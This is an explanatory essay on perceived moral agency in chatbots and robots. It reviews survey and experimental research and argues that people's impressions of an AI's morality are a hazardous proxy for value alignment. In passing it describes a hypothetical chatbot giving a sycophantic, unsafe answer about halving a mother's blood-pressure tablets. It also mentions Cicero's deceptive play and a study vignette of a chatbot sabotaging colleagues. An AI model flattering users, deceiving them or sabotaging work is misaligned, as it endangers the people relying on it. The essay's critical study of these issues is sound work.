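# Why perceived moral agency is a hazardous target for value-aligned AI

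## What is perceived moral agency, and how does it become a target?

Perceived moral agency is the degree to which people attribute moral agency to a machine, whatever its real capacities. Moral agency is the capacity to do right or wrong and to be answerable for it. Much of the early research concerned robots, but it now extends to chatbots built on large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that learn from text to produce text. This matters for AI safety because developers and evaluators often judge a system by what people think of it, and a system can make a good moral impression while behaving badly.

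Suppose a man who looks after his mother asks a chatbot whether he can halve her blood-pressure tablets, since they make her dizzy. The reply begins with how hard it is to care for a parent. It adds that a careless answer would be wrong, that her safety and dignity both matter, and that half a tablet should be fine. The chatbot does not ask which drug she takes. Another chatbot replies in two short sentences, telling him not to change the dose and to ring the pharmacist today.

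Whether a chatbot seems moral, whether it is a moral agent, and whether it acts as it should are three different questions. The chatbot that gives the caring reply probably seems more moral. The two chatbots may well be equal in moral agency, since both could run on the same model. The curt one behaves much better. The problem arises when someone asks people whether a chatbot seems moral and treats their answers as if they showed whether it acts as it should.

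### Moral agency and good conduct

In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) follow the philosopher Kenneth Himma in setting out what they call the standard view of moral agency. On this view, a moral agent must be able to choose freely based on rational deliberation. It must also know enough about moral requirements, such as that stealing is wrong, to apply them. Both capacities require consciousness. A bear that takes food from a campsite is conscious and pursues a goal, but it does not deserve blame for theft. The bear is still a moral patient, which means it can be treated rightly or wrongly, and anyone who tortured it for fun would wrong it.

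Some philosophers require less for moral agency. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, whom Formosa and colleagues discuss, define agency by interactivity, autonomy and adaptability, and would count some artificial systems as moral agents. Formosa and colleagues deny that current AI has even basic agency, but they allow that a future system could have limited moral agency without consciousness.

One can ask whether a system behaves well without settling whether it is a moral agent. Value alignment is the match between what an AI system does, and is disposed to do, and the human values it is meant to serve. Formosa and colleagues borrow an example to show how little moral agency this may require. One toaster burns the hand that touches it, while another has a light that warns the user when the metal is too hot. The second toaster's designer thought about harm, but the toaster itself does not deliberate.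 Neither toaster is a moral agent, yet the second serves its owner better. An LLM that reliably declined to guess at drug doses would be a far more complicated case of the same thing. Moral agency does not guarantee good behaviour either, since adult humans, the standard example of moral agents, sometimes lie and steal.

A robot can also seem less moral than it is. Jackson and Williams, in *On Perceived Social and Moral Agency in Natural Language Capable Robots*, describe a robot that is told to break "her phone" when the phrase could refer to either of two women's phones. Its language software resolves ambiguities before any moral check runs, so the robot asks whether to break Shauna's phone or Leah's, even though the moral check would have stopped it from breaking either. In their experiments, people who read or watched such exchanges overestimated the robot's willingness to carry out the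 forbidden action.

*Perceived Moral Agency of Non-Moral Entities* (2023), a position paper from Aalborg University, stresses the difference between having moral agency and being perceived to have it. It argues that the perception is a timely concern because social robots increasingly work in health and well-being, where it calls the alignment of robot behaviour with users' expectations "key". Matching expectations is narrower than value alignment, because a robot could do everything a patient expects and still harm the patient if the patient expects the wrong things.

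A target is the quantity that designers, trainers or evaluators try to raise. A proxy is a measurable quantity that they use in place of the one that matters. Value alignment is hard to measure, especially what a system would do in untested situations. Asking people whether a system seems moral is easier, so their answers are an attractive proxy.

### Banks's scale

Jaime Banks, a communication researcher, published the questionnaire that later studies of robots and chatbots keep using. According to *Perceived Moral Agency Scale (PMA)*, an entry in the HRI Scale Database of instruments for human–robot interaction, Banks's 2019 paper defines perceived moral agency as people's attribution of agency, morality, or both to a machine, "independent of whether it actually has agency or morality". The scale therefore measures observers' perceptions of a machine rather than the machine itself.

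Its ten items form two dimensions, morality and dependency. The morality items cover both reasoned and intuitive morality. Respondents rate how far they agree with statements to the effect that the machine can tell right from wrong or think through a moral question. The dependency items concern reliance on programming or other human control, for example that the machine does only what its programmers have made it do, and agreement counts as a sign that agency is missing. To rate as a full moral agent, a machine has to strike people as both morally capable and acting independently.

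Robots seldom achieve that. In *Optimus Primed*, participants who watched a video of a real robot on average rated it 3.11 for moral capacity and 5.81 for dependence on programming. Their answers to the dependency items were also less consistent with one another than their answers to the moral items. Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as answers to a set of items move together, was 0.75 for dependency and 0.91 for moral capacity.

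The two dimensions can vary separately. Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, adapted Banks's items to chatbots that give moral advice and reworded the dependency items positively, so that agreement meant more agency. They surveyed 758 people, nearly all students. Those who found the chatbots more likeable also rated them as more moral, but no more autonomous. A friendlier tone might therefore raise the morality score without changing the autonomy score, and a single total would not show which had changed.

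Banks also wrote a separate scale for moral patiency with N. D. Bowman. The HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Moral Patiency Scale (PMP)* (2024) lists its 18 items, including "This robot should be respected." The items measure what people think they owe the robot, not what they think it can do or answer for.

### Good, or to blame?

Other researchers use the name "moral agency" for a different measurement. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) asked 975 people in the United States about a range of AIs, animals, objects and humans. For each entity, they asked how morally wrong it would be for it to harm a person, and to what extent it would deserve to be held morally responsible for causing a negative outcome. They averaged the two answers to get the entity's moral agency score. The score doesn't measure whether people think the entity is morally good.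 Among the 14 AIs in the study, a Tesla Full Self-Driving car scored highest, probably because people had in mind that a car can kill somebody, not because they find it more conscientious than ChatGPT.

Even authors who adopt Banks's term can change its meaning. Jackson and Williams cite the 2019 scale, but explain perceived moral agency by saying that people expect robots to follow human norms and blame them for breaches. *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors* measures judgements of goodness and responsibility separately, on the stated grounds that goodness and blame are distinct judgements. Its 410 respondents judged a robot's behaviour in seven moral scenarios, rating how good or bad each response was and how much responsibility the robot had for it.

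In *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), 720 participants read about an office assistant, either a human or a chatbot. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, which got colleagues into trouble. In the neutral version, it downloaded ordinary software and everyone carried on working. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant was to do various good things, such as saving someone in danger at risk to itself, and various bad things, such as breaking the law against an authority's orders. Manoli and colleagues call the averages of these ratings positive and negative moral agency. For the chatbot, sabotage raised the negative score from 2.63 to 4.53 and lowered the positive score from 4.45 to 3.58.

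On Banks's 2019 scale, the saboteur seems to have less moral agency than the harmless chatbot, since the scale correlated at 0.65 with the chatbot's positive score and at −0.56 with its negative score. Respondents who see a chatbot as a capable villain will tend to give it a lower score on the scale. Yet doing wrong on purpose is about as clear an exercise of moral agency as there is, and the saboteur would presumably score rather high on questions like those of Ladak and colleagues. In *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy*, Banks defines moral agency as "capacities to be and do good (or bad)", but the 2019 scale appears to measure mostly the capacity for good.

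Making a chatbot seem good and making it seem blameworthy are different design goals. Scrupulous, considerate language might make it seem good. Making it seem blameworthy invites people to hold the product answerable for harm, and perhaps to look less hard at the company that sells it. A claim that some feature "increases perceived moral agency" is therefore hard to interpret without seeing the questions used to measure it.

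### Three routes from perception to target

Perceived moral agency becomes a target when people start to prefer systems that score higher on it. This can happen through rating scales that guide design, human judges in evaluations, and human preferences in training. Measuring the perception is not enough to make it a target. Liew and colleagues measure it to warn against inflating it, and they recommend disclaimers, markers of uncertainty, and prompts that challenge the user's assumptions.

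Rating scales are the most open of these routes, and a scale for a related perception, trustworthiness, shows how this route works. In *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues present the PT-LLM-8, an eight-item questionnaire that they tested on 752 LLM users in the United Kingdom. Each item begins "I trust my primary LLM will", and respondents rate it from 0 to 10. The items cover accurate information, secure handling of personal data, unbiased responses, avoidance of harmful content, good performance across topics, clear explanations of how the LLM produces its responses, use of feedback to correct errors, and compliance with the law.

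The dimensions come from TrustLLM, a framework that tests the models themselves on more than thirty datasets. Yankouskaya and colleagues replaced TrustLLM's machine ethics dimension, the one closest to moral agency, with legal compliance. They could find no wording for machine ethics that would let respondents judge it reliably.

Yankouskaya and colleagues distinguish perceived from actual trustworthiness and explain how people can trust a system too much or too little. One use they propose for their scale, checking whether users notice technical safeguards, is consistent with that distinction. But they also offer the scale "to guide system design", where the distinction is easy to overlook. For example, users answering the item on personal data cannot inspect a company's servers, but they can see a padlock icon and a reassuring sentence. A product team told to raise the score could improve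 security or, more cheaply, add the sentence.

Two features of the study add to the worry. The eight answers were so closely correlated (alpha was 0.90) that the scale effectively measures one thing, which looks more like a general impression than eight separate assessments. The sample also included only people who used their LLM almost daily or relied on it significantly, so it provides little evidence about people who tried one and gave up.

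Evaluations with human judges can also make perceived moral agency a target, though less visibly. An evaluator shows people moral advice from an LLM alongside advice from humans and asks which is better. Liew and colleagues cite studies in which judges rated LLM responses above those of laypeople and even professional ethicists, and they suspect that polish, empathy and moral vocabulary explain much of the difference. If a developer uses results like these to decide which model to release, the developer is selecting for the judges' impression, even if the result is reported as moral reasoning.

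Training on human preferences can reward an LLM for seeming moral even if nobody uses a moral questionnaire or writes "seem moral" into the instructions. Usually, people compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. A separate model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the LLM towards replies that this model scores highly. A rater who has half a minute and doesn't know pharmacology may well choose the reply about the tablets that speaks of safety and dignity, and the training then rewards more replies like it. Liew and colleagues are especially wary of sycophancy in moral advice, where a model tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. A sycophantic reply to the man with the dizzy mother would say that half a tablet is enough, because he hoped to hear that.

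## What kinds of mind do people see in machines?

Someone who says that a chatbot can tell right from wrong is crediting it with some kind of mind. Psychologists call attributing mental capacities to a person, an animal or a thing "mind perception". Much of the research on moral judgements of machines assumes that perceived moral agency follows from perceived mind. If so, raising a system's moral score requires knowing which mental capacities to suggest, and researchers disagree about that.

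### Experience and mental agency

The usual starting point is *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), a one-page paper that analysed 2,399 online surveys about 13 characters. Seven were living humans, ranging from a fetus to the respondent. The others were a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, and Kismet, a "sociable" robot that responded to people with its gaze, facial expressions and babble. Each survey covered one of 18 mental capacities, such as feeling pain or making plans. For each of the 78 possible pairs of characters, the respondent said which had more of that capacity.

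For each capacity, Gray and colleagues averaged the comparisons to give every character a score. They then checked which capacities produced similar rankings of the characters. Hunger and fear did, for example, and so did self-control and memory. A principal components analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that can reproduce such correlations, found two. Experience, the perceived capacity to sense and feel, explained 88% of the variance. What Gray and colleagues called agency, the perceived capacity to plan, act and control oneself, explained 8%. Later authors also call it mental agency, which helps distinguish it from moral agency. God scored high on mental agency and low on experience. Kismet scored about as low as the dead woman on experience, but between the chimpanzee and the five-year-old girl on mental agency.

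In further surveys, respondents compared pairs of the same characters and judged which would more deserve punishment if both had caused a person's death. Their answers correlated at 0.82 with mental agency and 0.22 with experience. Respondents also judged which character it would be more painful to harm, and those answers correlated at 0.85 with experience and 0.26 with mental agency. Gray and colleagues concluded that people link mental agency to moral agency, and experience to moral patiency. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) later built a general theory of moral judgement on this pairing, in which people understand a wrong as something an intentional agent does to a suffering patient.

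The link with moral agency is partly built in, however, because the dimension that is supposed to explain moral agency already contains a good deal of it. One of the 18 capacities was "morality", which Gray and colleagues explained to respondents as telling right from wrong and trying to do the right thing. It had a loading of 0.93 on mental agency, higher than any other capacity except self-control. The punishment question avoids this problem, but its correlations rest on 13 data points, one per character, and only one character was a machine.

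### Two rival structures

Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, object to the 2007 study's method. Participants judged only one capacity per survey, so the results show how people rank characters but not which capacities they think belong together. A dog and a child might both rank high on joy and pain without anybody thinking that joy and pain are closely related.

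Weisman and colleagues therefore had each participant rate an entity on 40 capacities instead of comparing pairs of characters, to see what else people granted a robot when they granted it, say, intentions. The first studies used a beetle and a robot, because people disagree about what those can do, and the last used 21 entities, from a stapler to an adult human. The ratings formed three groups of capacities every time. "Body" covered hunger, pain, tiredness and, oddly, free will. "Heart" covered pride, guilt, embarrassment, self-restraint and telling right from wrong. "Mind" covered seeing, remembering, making choices and working toward a goal. When Weisman and colleagues went back to comparing pairs of characters, they found the original two dimensions again, even with their own longer list of capacities. The number of dimensions therefore seems to depend on the question participants are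 asked, and both answers may be right.

Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, also found three dimensions, but they group capacities differently. The first is affect, which includes hunger and pain as well as emotions. The second, "moral and mental regulation", combines values, obligations and shame with deliberating and planning. The third, "reality interaction", covers perceiving, knowing, remembering and communicating. Mental agency as Gray and colleagues understood it is split between the last two, though these still correlated at 0.42 in Malle's first study. When Malle asked which capacities people would *want* a home or military robot to have, the moral ones separated even from the social ones.

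Malle thinks "heart" is a poor label for a group that includes moral capacities and self-control. But both accounts put telling right from wrong in a different group from remembering, perceiving and communicating, and that matters more here than the labels. On the two-dimensional account, an AI agent that remembers every instruction and finishes a long task should therefore seem more morally capable. On either of the other two accounts, people could admire these abilities and still doubt that the agent knows right from wrong.

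The choice also affects which shortcut would best raise the score. Expressions of guilt or concern should help if Weisman and colleagues are right, and a show of deliberation might work as well if Malle is right. An LLM can produce either in a sentence. LLMs' ratings also have more room to rise on feeling than on thinking. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that 470 people rated LLMs on 40 capacities, with averages on a seven-point scale of 4.60 for cognitive capacities, 1.75 for emotional ones and 1.12 for physiological ones.

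### How 14 AIs compare with a rock, a cat and a corporation

Kismet was a single robot from before the age of chatbots. Ladak and colleagues studied 26 entities, 14 of them AIs, including ChatGPT, Siri, the companion chatbot Replika, the mental health chatbot Wysa, a Roomba vacuum cleaner and a robotic puppy called Jennie. The other 12 included a plate, a river, a corporation and an adult human. Each participant saw 13 of the 26, chosen at random, and the US sample was representative by age, sex and ethnicity.

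Participants answered two questions on each of four qualities, using a scale from 0 to 100. For mental agency, they rated how far the entity can make plans and work towards goals, and how far it can exercise self-control. For experience, they rated how far it can feel pain and how far it can feel pleasure, physical or emotional. For moral agency, they answered the two questions described earlier, about harm and responsibility. For moral patiency, they rated how wrong it would be to harm the entity and how much moral concern it deserves.

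| Quality | Lowest-rated AI | Highest-rated AI | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental agency | Jennie, 21.9 | Cicero, 39.4 | 93.7 |
| Experience | Roomba, 4.9 | Jennie, 16.9 | 96.9 |
| Moral agency | Roomba, 23.2 | Tesla Full Self-Driving car, 54.6 | 94.3 |
| Moral patiency | Roomba, 18.4 | Jennie, 35.9 | 95.4 |

The AIs scored barely higher than inanimate objects on experience, and ChatGPT's score did not differ significantly from a rock's. Their moral agency scores were higher and varied much more. The Roomba scored level with a crab, AlphaZero (a program that plays chess and Go) with a chicken, ChatGPT with a cat, and the Tesla with a chimpanzee. A corporation scored well above all the AIs.

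Cicero suggests that perceived moral agency doesn't simply follow perceived mental agency. Meta built it to play Diplomacy, a strategy game of alliances and betrayals, and participants read that it could "negotiate, cooperate, and use deceptive strategies". They rated it highest of the 14 AIs in mental agency, yet its moral agency rating was significantly higher than those of only two others, the Roomba and AlphaZero. The ability to deceive people is about the most morally significant fact in any of the descriptions, but it doesn't seem to have raised Cicero's moral agency rating much, presumably because the people it deceives only lose a board game.

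Ladak and colleagues used regressions to test how perceived mind relates to perceived morality. Among the AIs, each extra point of mental agency was associated with 0.28 points more moral agency, and each extra point of experience with 0.26 points more. But in the 2007 study, experience was only weakly related to who deserved punishment. For moral patiency, the figures were 0.20 for mental agency and 0.43 for experience, which is closer to the original theory.

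The near-tie between 0.28 and 0.26 doesn't appear when Ladak and colleagues put all 26 entities into one model. In that model, the figures for AIs were about 0.36 for mental agency and 0.10 for experience, compared with 0.42 and roughly zero for the other entities. Apparent feeling seems to add something to an AI's perceived moral agency in both models, but the amount differs. These are correlations, so they can't establish that making an AI seem to feel would make it seem more of a moral agent.

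Perceived mental agency and experience together explained only 11% of the variance in the AIs' moral agency ratings. The largest gap between any two AIs was about 18 points for mental agency and 12 points for experience. At the rates above, those gaps correspond to differences of about five and three points in moral agency, but the Tesla and the Roomba differed by 31.

Most of that difference must have another source, and Ladak and colleagues suggest it is the kind and severity of harm that each AI could cause. That would explain the Tesla's score and the fairly high scores of Wysa and Replika, which could do serious psychological damage. The researchers didn't test this, though, and the measure may contribute to the pattern, since one of its two questions is about harming a person.

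Participants saw only a name, a picture and two sentences about each AI, with no evidence of how it behaved. If the company behind Wysa replaced the underlying model overnight with one that gave dangerous advice, or made Wysa much safer, the name, the cartoon penguin and the two sentences would stay the same, and so would the score in a study like this one. Yet moving the same model from a board game into a therapy app might raise its perceived moral agency considerably. This isn't a flaw in the study, which set out to map perceptions, but it is a serious problem for anyone who would use such a score as a target for value alignment, because the score can change with an AI's job and appearance but doesn't measure its behaviour.

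### Describing an AI as autonomous or sentient

Because Ladak and colleagues compared existing products, they could not separate one perceived capacity from another. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) separated them by inventing an assistant called Corion and varying its description. In four preregistered experiments with 2,702 US adults, some participants read that Corion was autonomous (it governed itself) and some that it was sentient (it could sense and feel).

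Each description consisted of seven statements and a short story about a cool breeze. The autonomous Corion turned itself on when the room cooled, dropped its maths calculations and decided to read about wind. The sentient Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze and stayed content for a long time. The comparison groups read matching descriptions in which Corion lacked the capacity in question. Everyone then read about the same working day, in which Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime.

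The first experiment (254 people) varied only autonomy, and the second (256 people) varied only sentience. The table gives the effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Outcome | Effect of autonomy | Effect of sentience |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived autonomy of Corion | 3.20 | 1.64 |
| Perceived sentience of Corion | 1.30 | 2.91 |
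| Perceived mind of Corion | 1.47 | 2.14 |
| Belief that AIs deserve respectful treatment | 0.44 | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Belief that fairness applies to AIs | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Perceived harm from AI | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Support for banning advanced AI | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.30 |

The first two rows are the most useful for a designer. People who read only that Corion acted independently also thought it was more able to feel, and people who read only about its feelings thought it was more independent. Both effects were large. A company that advertises an AI agent as acting on its own may therefore lead customers to think the agent also has feelings. A companion chatbot that talks about its moods may likewise seem to have goals of its own.

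The third and fourth experiments, with 741 and 1,451 people, tested all four combinations of the two descriptions. Sentience again raised perceived mind more than autonomy did. In the fourth experiment, partial eta squared, the share of variance due to one factor after setting aside the others, was 0.49 for sentience and 0.11 for autonomy. Across all four experiments and seven outcomes, the average effect was 0.90 for sentience and 0.70 for autonomy. Some of this difference probably comes from the questionnaire, since the mind scale includes items such as "having feelings", which the sentience description almost states outright. Autonomy raised perceived harm more consistently, doing so in all three experiments that varied autonomy, whereas sentience raised it only in the second experiment.

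Pauketat and colleagues found that a few sentences can change how much mind people see in an AI, and Ladak and colleagues found that people who see more mind in an AI tend to see more moral agency in it. It would be reasonable to expect the same sentences to raise perceived moral agency too, but the experiments did not test this because Pauketat and colleagues did not measure moral agency. Also, descriptions that changed perceived mind by one and a half to two standard deviations changed moral beliefs about how to treat AIs by only less than half a standard deviation.

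### Changes with setting and time

Different people can give the same machine different ratings, and so can the same person on different occasions. Ladak and colleagues describe earlier work in which people rated ChatGPT higher on mental agency and experience after seeing it answer three short prompts. Pauketat and colleagues cite a study in which people attributed more emotion, but not more thought, to robots with a social purpose than to robots with an economic one. They also cite evidence that merely imagining others treating a robot kindly makes people see more mind in it.

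Conversation may also have an effect, although the evidence is thin. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, recruited 46 people at places such as fairs, shops and a museum, and had them chat with a Replika companion for 15 minutes. Before the chat, half read that the companion had a deep mind and emotion, and half that it was a program without either. On a seven-point scale, ratings of mental agency rose by 0.52 in the first group and 0.22 in the second. Ratings of experience rose by 0.11 in the first group and fell by 0.22 in the second. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Participants also rated AI in general before the chat but this particular companion afterward, so part of the change may reflect that switch.

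Perceptions of an AI also change with longer use. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), people who already had an AI companion at first saw a new chatbot much as they saw their own, but their perceptions of it shifted significantly from week to week. Public events may also affect how people respond to AI. In Pauketat and colleagues' second experiment, reading about a sentient Corion made people more favourable to bans on advanced AI. It made them less favourable in the third experiment and neither more nor less favourable in the fourth. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that the reversal might be due to news about AI after ChatGPT's release, or to the explicit labels "autonomy" and "sentience", which they removed for the fourth experiment.

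A developer who tracked perceived moral agency from one release to the next would face all of these problems. A higher score could mean that the model had improved, or that users had grown attached to it or watched a film about a sentient robot. To distinguish these explanations, the developer would have to show the old and new versions to comparable groups of people at the same time, and even then would learn only which version made the better impression.

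## What makes a machine seem more like a moral agent?

Designers can influence perceived moral agency only indirectly, by changing cues, which are features of a system or its presentation that raise or lower the moral agency people attribute to it. Researchers have tested several cues on chatbots. A theory from 2007 helps explain why such cues work.

### Why people treat things as human

*On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) proposes a theory of why people anthropomorphize, or attribute human characteristics to something that is not human, more at some times than at others. Its three factors are available knowledge about humans, the need to predict and explain, and the wish for company.

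People know more about humans than about any other kind of agent, so they apply that knowledge to anything that seems human. Chicago Booth's article on Epley's research, *Are you looking at me*, gives eyes and a voice as examples of features that prompt this. A text chatbot has neither, but it writes fluent sentences and calls itself "I". It also apologises for its mistakes, which until recently almost only people did in writing.

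The need to predict and explain matters most when something behaves oddly. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making sense by making sentient*, found that unpredictability increases anthropomorphism. An LLM can answer the same question differently on different days, and few users could say why, so "it changed its mind" is an easy explanation. If the finding carries over to chatbots, an erratic chatbot could seem to have more of a mind than a consistent one, which would be a problem for anyone who wants consistent moral advice.

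The wish for company varies from user to user. Live Science's *Loneliness Breeds Belief in Supernatural* describes research led by Epley suggesting that lonely people may create social connections by anthropomorphising gadgets such as computers and cars. A chatbot is much easier to anthropomorphise than a car because it replies at any hour and asks how the user's day went. The same chatbot may therefore seem more human to a lonely user than to someone with plenty of company.

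None of this guarantees that people will see a *moral* agent. Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, separate the human-like features a designer builds in from the human qualities an observer infers. They imagine a robot that has eyes and moves away when someone approaches. One observer might think the robot is frightened, and another that it is politely making room. Both anthropomorphise the robot, but only the second credits it with any grasp of how to treat people. An observer who knows how robots work might not anthropomorphise it at all, concluding instead that the eyes are there to make people comfortable.

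### Warmth and empathy

*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) used one model, Google's Gemini 2.0, and varied its manner by changing its instructions. The 115 participants, whose average age was 21, had 18 interactions each, or more than 2,000 in total. For about half the participants, the instructions set the chatbot's warmth and competence to a minimal, medium or maximal level. For the rest, they set its cognitive empathy (working out what the user feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling). Participants rated the chatbot on seven-point scales after every second interaction.

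| Quality raised from minimal to maximal | Change in human-likeness | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Competence | No significant effect | +2.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | No significant effect |

Most of the rise in human-likeness came between the minimal and medium levels of warmth, and going from medium to maximal made no significant difference. Avoiding coldness may be enough to make a chatbot seem human. Greater competence made people trust the chatbot much more without making it seem any more human.

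Each participant discussed one of four topics: biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. The evidence that people humanise a chatbot more when they discuss relationships than when they discuss biology is weak. Kadambi and colleagues say in their summary that personal topics strengthened the effects, but topic explained little in their models, and no difference between individual topics survived correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers also didn't ask participants whether the chatbot could tell right from wrong. The study shows that warmth makes a chatbot seem more human, which is at most a step towards seeming moral.

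### Companion, tool or machine

What people hear about LLMs can affect how they perceive them, even if the LLMs stay the same. In the study by Chen and colleagues, three groups each watched a different video of less than five minutes before rating LLMs' mental capacities, and a fourth group watched nothing. The videos had the same narrator, introduction, conclusion and explanation of how LLMs learn from data. They differed in one section, based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three ways of explaining complex behaviour, which presented LLMs as machines explained by their mechanism, tools explained by their purpose, or companions explained by their intentions.

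People who saw the video presenting LLMs as companions attributed more mental capacities to LLMs than the other groups did. The videos presenting LLMs as machines or tools made no difference to these ratings. Five minutes of hearing LLMs described as machines doesn't seem to undo the impression that they have minds.

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern nine months later with 604 people. This time they also tested how people used LLM answers to factual questions. Those who had seen the machine video were less likely to rely on logically inconsistent answers. A message can therefore make people more careful without changing how much mind they attribute to an LLM, and a developer who measured only perceived mind would miss this benefit.

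### Intelligence

People also expect more intelligent machines to be more moral. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, found this repeatedly in nine preregistered studies with nearly 4,000 people. In one, participants read that experts had rated either a man called Tom or a system called OmegaAI as extremely high or very low in intelligence, and were told to assume the experts were right. High intelligence made both Tom and OmegaAI seem more moral.

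In another study, Tom or OmegaAI began with very low intelligence and became vastly more intelligent, Tom by taking a pill and OmegaAI through an advance in machine learning. The change raised participants' expectations of the AI's morality more than of the man's. An agent that became more moral also seemed more intelligent.

Participants might only have been making the sensible guess that a more intelligent system knows more about right and wrong. Myers and Everett therefore told new participants to think of intelligence purely as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. They also split morality into understanding and motivation. Moral understanding covered knowing moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, and explaining why an action was wrong. Moral motivation covered caring about harm, helping others and being fair.

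Greater intelligence raised ratings of both understanding and motivation. The effect on understanding was larger, but the effect on motivation was substantial and again stronger for the AI. When OmegaAI became more intelligent, its motivation ratings rose by 1.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.56 for Tom.

The step from intelligence to motivation is the doubtful one, because being good at achieving goals doesn't determine which goals an agent has. Myers and Everett base this objection on Nick Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Some philosophers disagree, arguing that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover moral truths and that moral reasons motivate any rational agent who recognises them.

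Inferring good motives from intelligence also has a practical defence, because the more capable AI systems now in use do tend to agree better with human moral judgements. Myers and Everett accept this, but attribute it mostly to deliberate safety training. The inference therefore depends on developers continuing that training, and it will mislead people about a capable model released without it.

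The effect has limits. The supplement to *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* reports that in one pilot study, people did not expect even the highly intelligent AI to be more moral than humans. Greater intelligence also did not reliably make an AI seem safer. Depending on the study, perceived danger rose, stayed the same or, in one case with weak evidence, fell slightly. People seem able to believe both that a more intelligent AI would have better intentions and that it could do more damage. Participants also knew almost nothing about OmegaAI besides its intelligence, so the effect might shrink once people can watch a system act.

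### Matching the tone to the stakes

*New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026), an article on the news site PsyPost, describes an experiment that measured perceived moral agency after a real conversation. Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao published the experiment in *Computers in Human Behavior* as "Not warm or cold, but appropriate". The 447 participants, mostly young, educated people in Chinese cities, first talked with a chatbot about stress for about six minutes. Some had a warm chatbot that used sympathetic phrases and emojis, while others had a competent one that was formal, logical and focused on the task.

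Participants then read a moral dilemma in which someone might be harmed or, in the more serious version, die. The chatbot gave a scripted recommendation, either to accept a smaller harm to prevent a larger one or to cause no harm at all.

Style alone had little effect. People did not clearly see more moral emotion (concern and sympathy for others) in the warm chatbot, or more moral agency in the competent one. The effect of style depended on the stakes. When nobody's life was at risk, people tended to see more moral emotion in the warm chatbot and to trust it more. In life-or-death cases, they saw more moral agency and more moral emotion in the competent one, especially if it recommended accepting the smaller harm. A warm touch such as an emoji may seem flippant when somebody could die.

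This null result for style is compatible with the large effect of warmth on human-likeness that Kadambi and colleagues found. They compared a warm chatbot with one instructed to show as little warmth as possible, while Zhang and Zhao compared a warm chatbot with a competent one. If warmth and competence both make a chatbot seem moral, comparing them directly could easily show no difference.

The chatbot that refused to harm anyone got slightly lower ratings for moral emotion than the one that accepted the trade-off. Zhang suggests that participants saw accepting the trade-off as concern for saving as many lives as possible. The recommendation affected the score, so a developer who wanted a higher score would have reason to change the chatbot's advice as well as its tone.

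### Does seeming human make a chatbot seem moral?

The survey by Liew and colleagues covers the step that the experiments on warmth and companionship leave out. Respondents in Malaysia read about dilemmas that young adults might face, about issues such as consent, abortion, and conflicts between religion and personal choice. They imagined asking ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude for advice, without actually talking to a chatbot, and then rated such chatbots on six qualities.

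Four of these came from the Godspeed questionnaire, a standard set of scales for rating impressions of robots: anthropomorphism, animacy (seeming alive and responsive), likeability and intelligence. The other two were the dimensions of Banks's scale, perceived morality and what Liew and colleagues call perceived agency (close to autonomy). The table shows how strongly each perception predicted the last two. A figure of 0.20 means people who rated a chatbot one standard deviation higher on the first quality rated it 0.20 standard deviations higher on the second, other things being equal.

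| Perceived quality | Link with perceived agency | Direct link with perceived morality |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | 0.145 | 0.008 (not significant) |
| Animacy | 0.333 | 0.051 (not significant) |
| Intelligence | 0.041 (not significant) | 0.198 |
| Likeability | −0.002 (not significant) | 0.209 |
| Agency | – | 0.277 |

People who found chatbots more human-like also tended to find them more moral, with an estimated correlation of about 0.42. But the direct link disappeared after controlling for the other perceptions. The remaining link was indirect, through perceived agency. Respondents who found chatbots more human-like saw them as more autonomous, and those who saw them as more autonomous also saw them as more moral. This indirect link is very small, at 0.04 (0.145 × 0.277), compared with 0.09 for animacy.

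Intelligence and likeability, by contrast, predicted perceived morality directly, without making chatbots seem more autonomous. This fits the experiments, in which competence didn't make Gemini seem more human but intelligence did make OmegaAI seem more moral. A chatbot may therefore come to seem moral in at least two ways, by seeming like an independent agent or by seeming clever and pleasant. Fluent wording may contribute to the second, as *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues.

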